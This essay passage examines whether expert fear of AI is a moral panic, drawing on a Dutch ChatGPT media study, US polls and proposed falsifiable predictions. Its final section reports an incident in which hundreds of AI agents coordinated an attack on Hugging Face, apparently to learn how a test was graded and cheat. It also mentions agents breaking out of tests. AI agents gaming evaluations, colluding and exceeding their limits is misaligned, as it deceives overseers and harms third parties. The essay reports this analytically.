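Experts can be alarmed without causing a public panic. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, looked for a developing panic about ChatGPT in the Netherlands. They collected 2,056 news articles that mentioned ChatGPT between January and October 2023, and surveyed the same group of Dutch adults four times over those months. After the team removed careless answers, 1,212 people remained in the first round and 750 in the last. Based on Cohen's theory, we would expect the coverage to grow and become more negative, and readers to follow it.

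The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared during the study, but no panic followed. The share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell. The proportion of respondents who had heard of it rose from 56% to 88%, and people who saw more of the coverage tended to learn about it sooner. But reading more negative coverage had no detectable effect on what they thought ChatGPT would do to society. On a scale from 1 (it will make society worse) to 7 (better), the average was 3.58 at the start, 3.32 in March and April, and 3.59 by the autumn. The dip came at about the time of the pause letter, but the letter may not have caused it, because each round included people who had only just heard of ChatGPT.

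Dubèl and colleagues' software scored only sentences that contained the word "ChatGPT". A sentence warning that "artificial intelligence" might wipe out humanity would not have affected the score, and an article on the extinction statement that never mentioned ChatGPT would not have been in the sample. The study therefore shows that the Dutch did not panic about a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about whether they panicked about extinction.

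They offer three explanations for the calm. ChatGPT may differ from earlier technologies because it mostly affects skilled workers rather than children. Journalists and politicians may have learned to respond to new technology more calmly, in which case the theory describes an earlier period. Or the panic may not have started yet.

Three years later, a panic may have started. Axios wrote in September 2026 that an "online panic" had broken out after Coxon's resignation. But many people already believed AI might destroy humanity before he spoke. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought this was somewhat or very likely. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

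People who say that AI will probably destroy humanity but still use it to write their emails are not behaving as if they were terrified. Perhaps they don't quite believe what they told the pollster, or can't see what they could do about it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll, says that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The public was concerned by then, and some people were hostile to the companies, which meets two of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria. We can't yet tell whether the scare will subside quickly, and people still disagree about whether it was out of proportion.

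### What an amended theory would have to forbid

Theories of panic could cover experts with little change. In *The Last Moral Panic*, Greco and Brown define moral panic as collective behaviour meant to correct something and based on "an irrational belief that exaggerates the threat posed by a social problem". The definition doesn't specify who must hold the belief. Their bibliography includes a study of a moral panic within humanitarian aid, so at least one scholar has looked for a panic within a profession.

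The word "irrational" matters because a group of scientists can reason carefully from poor information and still get the wrong answer, which is an error rather than a panic. An expert panic would require members of a profession to become more afraid of their own work than the evidence justifies *because* they are reacting to one another. A theory of expert panic would complement the grassroots, elite and interest-group theories, none of which starts with people who know the technology and sincerely fear it.

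This amendment is dangerous unless it also rules something out. If ordinary people, elites, campaigners and experts can all start a panic, any alarm will fit the theory. It would fit both a calm public in 2023, which the panic hadn't yet reached, and a frightened one in 2026. To be useful, the amended theory should make at least three predictions that could turn out false.

1. Experts' fear should rise when they mix with frightened colleagues, and should depend much less on what the technology does.
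2. Well-informed people outside the community should be much calmer than those inside it.
3. Reassuring results should do little to calm the experts while the panic lasts.

The first prediction fits the dates poorly. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds around the time of ChatGPT. insider.gr recounts that people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, and that they regained attention after AI agents began to break out of tests. A panic that fed only on itself would have grown without such incidents. The survey median did double between 2023 and the end of 2024 without any, but AI also improved quickly in that time, so the increase does not specifically support the theory.

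The evidence on the second is mixed. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about an accident that kills 50 people, but in 2022 they were far less worried about extinction. The Harvard audience's answers suggest that people who seek out the subject can have much higher estimates than researchers in general, but the answers can't show whether the event's subject frightened people or they came because they were already frightened.

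Nobody can test the third prediction until builders say what would reassure them. The DNA researchers changed their minds when the experiments went well, so on this definition they were mistaken but did not panic. A laboratory head who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe could name a result that would lower his estimate to 5%, such as a reliable way to read a model's goals before its release. If researchers achieved that result and his estimate stayed the same, his critics would have better evidence of panic than any they have now.

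### What incident reports add

Records of what AI systems have done don't depend on anyone's motives or fears. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Reports like this can show that people were too afraid or not afraid enough. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was graded so that they could cheat, and someone who had read only the headlines might have imagined a worse aim. But the agents also coordinated on a scale that a sceptic in 2023 could reasonably have called science fiction. A builder who had predicted this would deserve more trust about what comes next than one who had predicted something else.

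The investigators still relied on OpenAI for access, and a company can invite outsiders to examine one incident and not another. A few hundred agents cheating on a test is also not enough evidence to calculate the chance of extinction. But an incident report can settle smaller questions on which that chance depends, such as whether agents ignore their limits, whether they cooperate and how long people take to notice.
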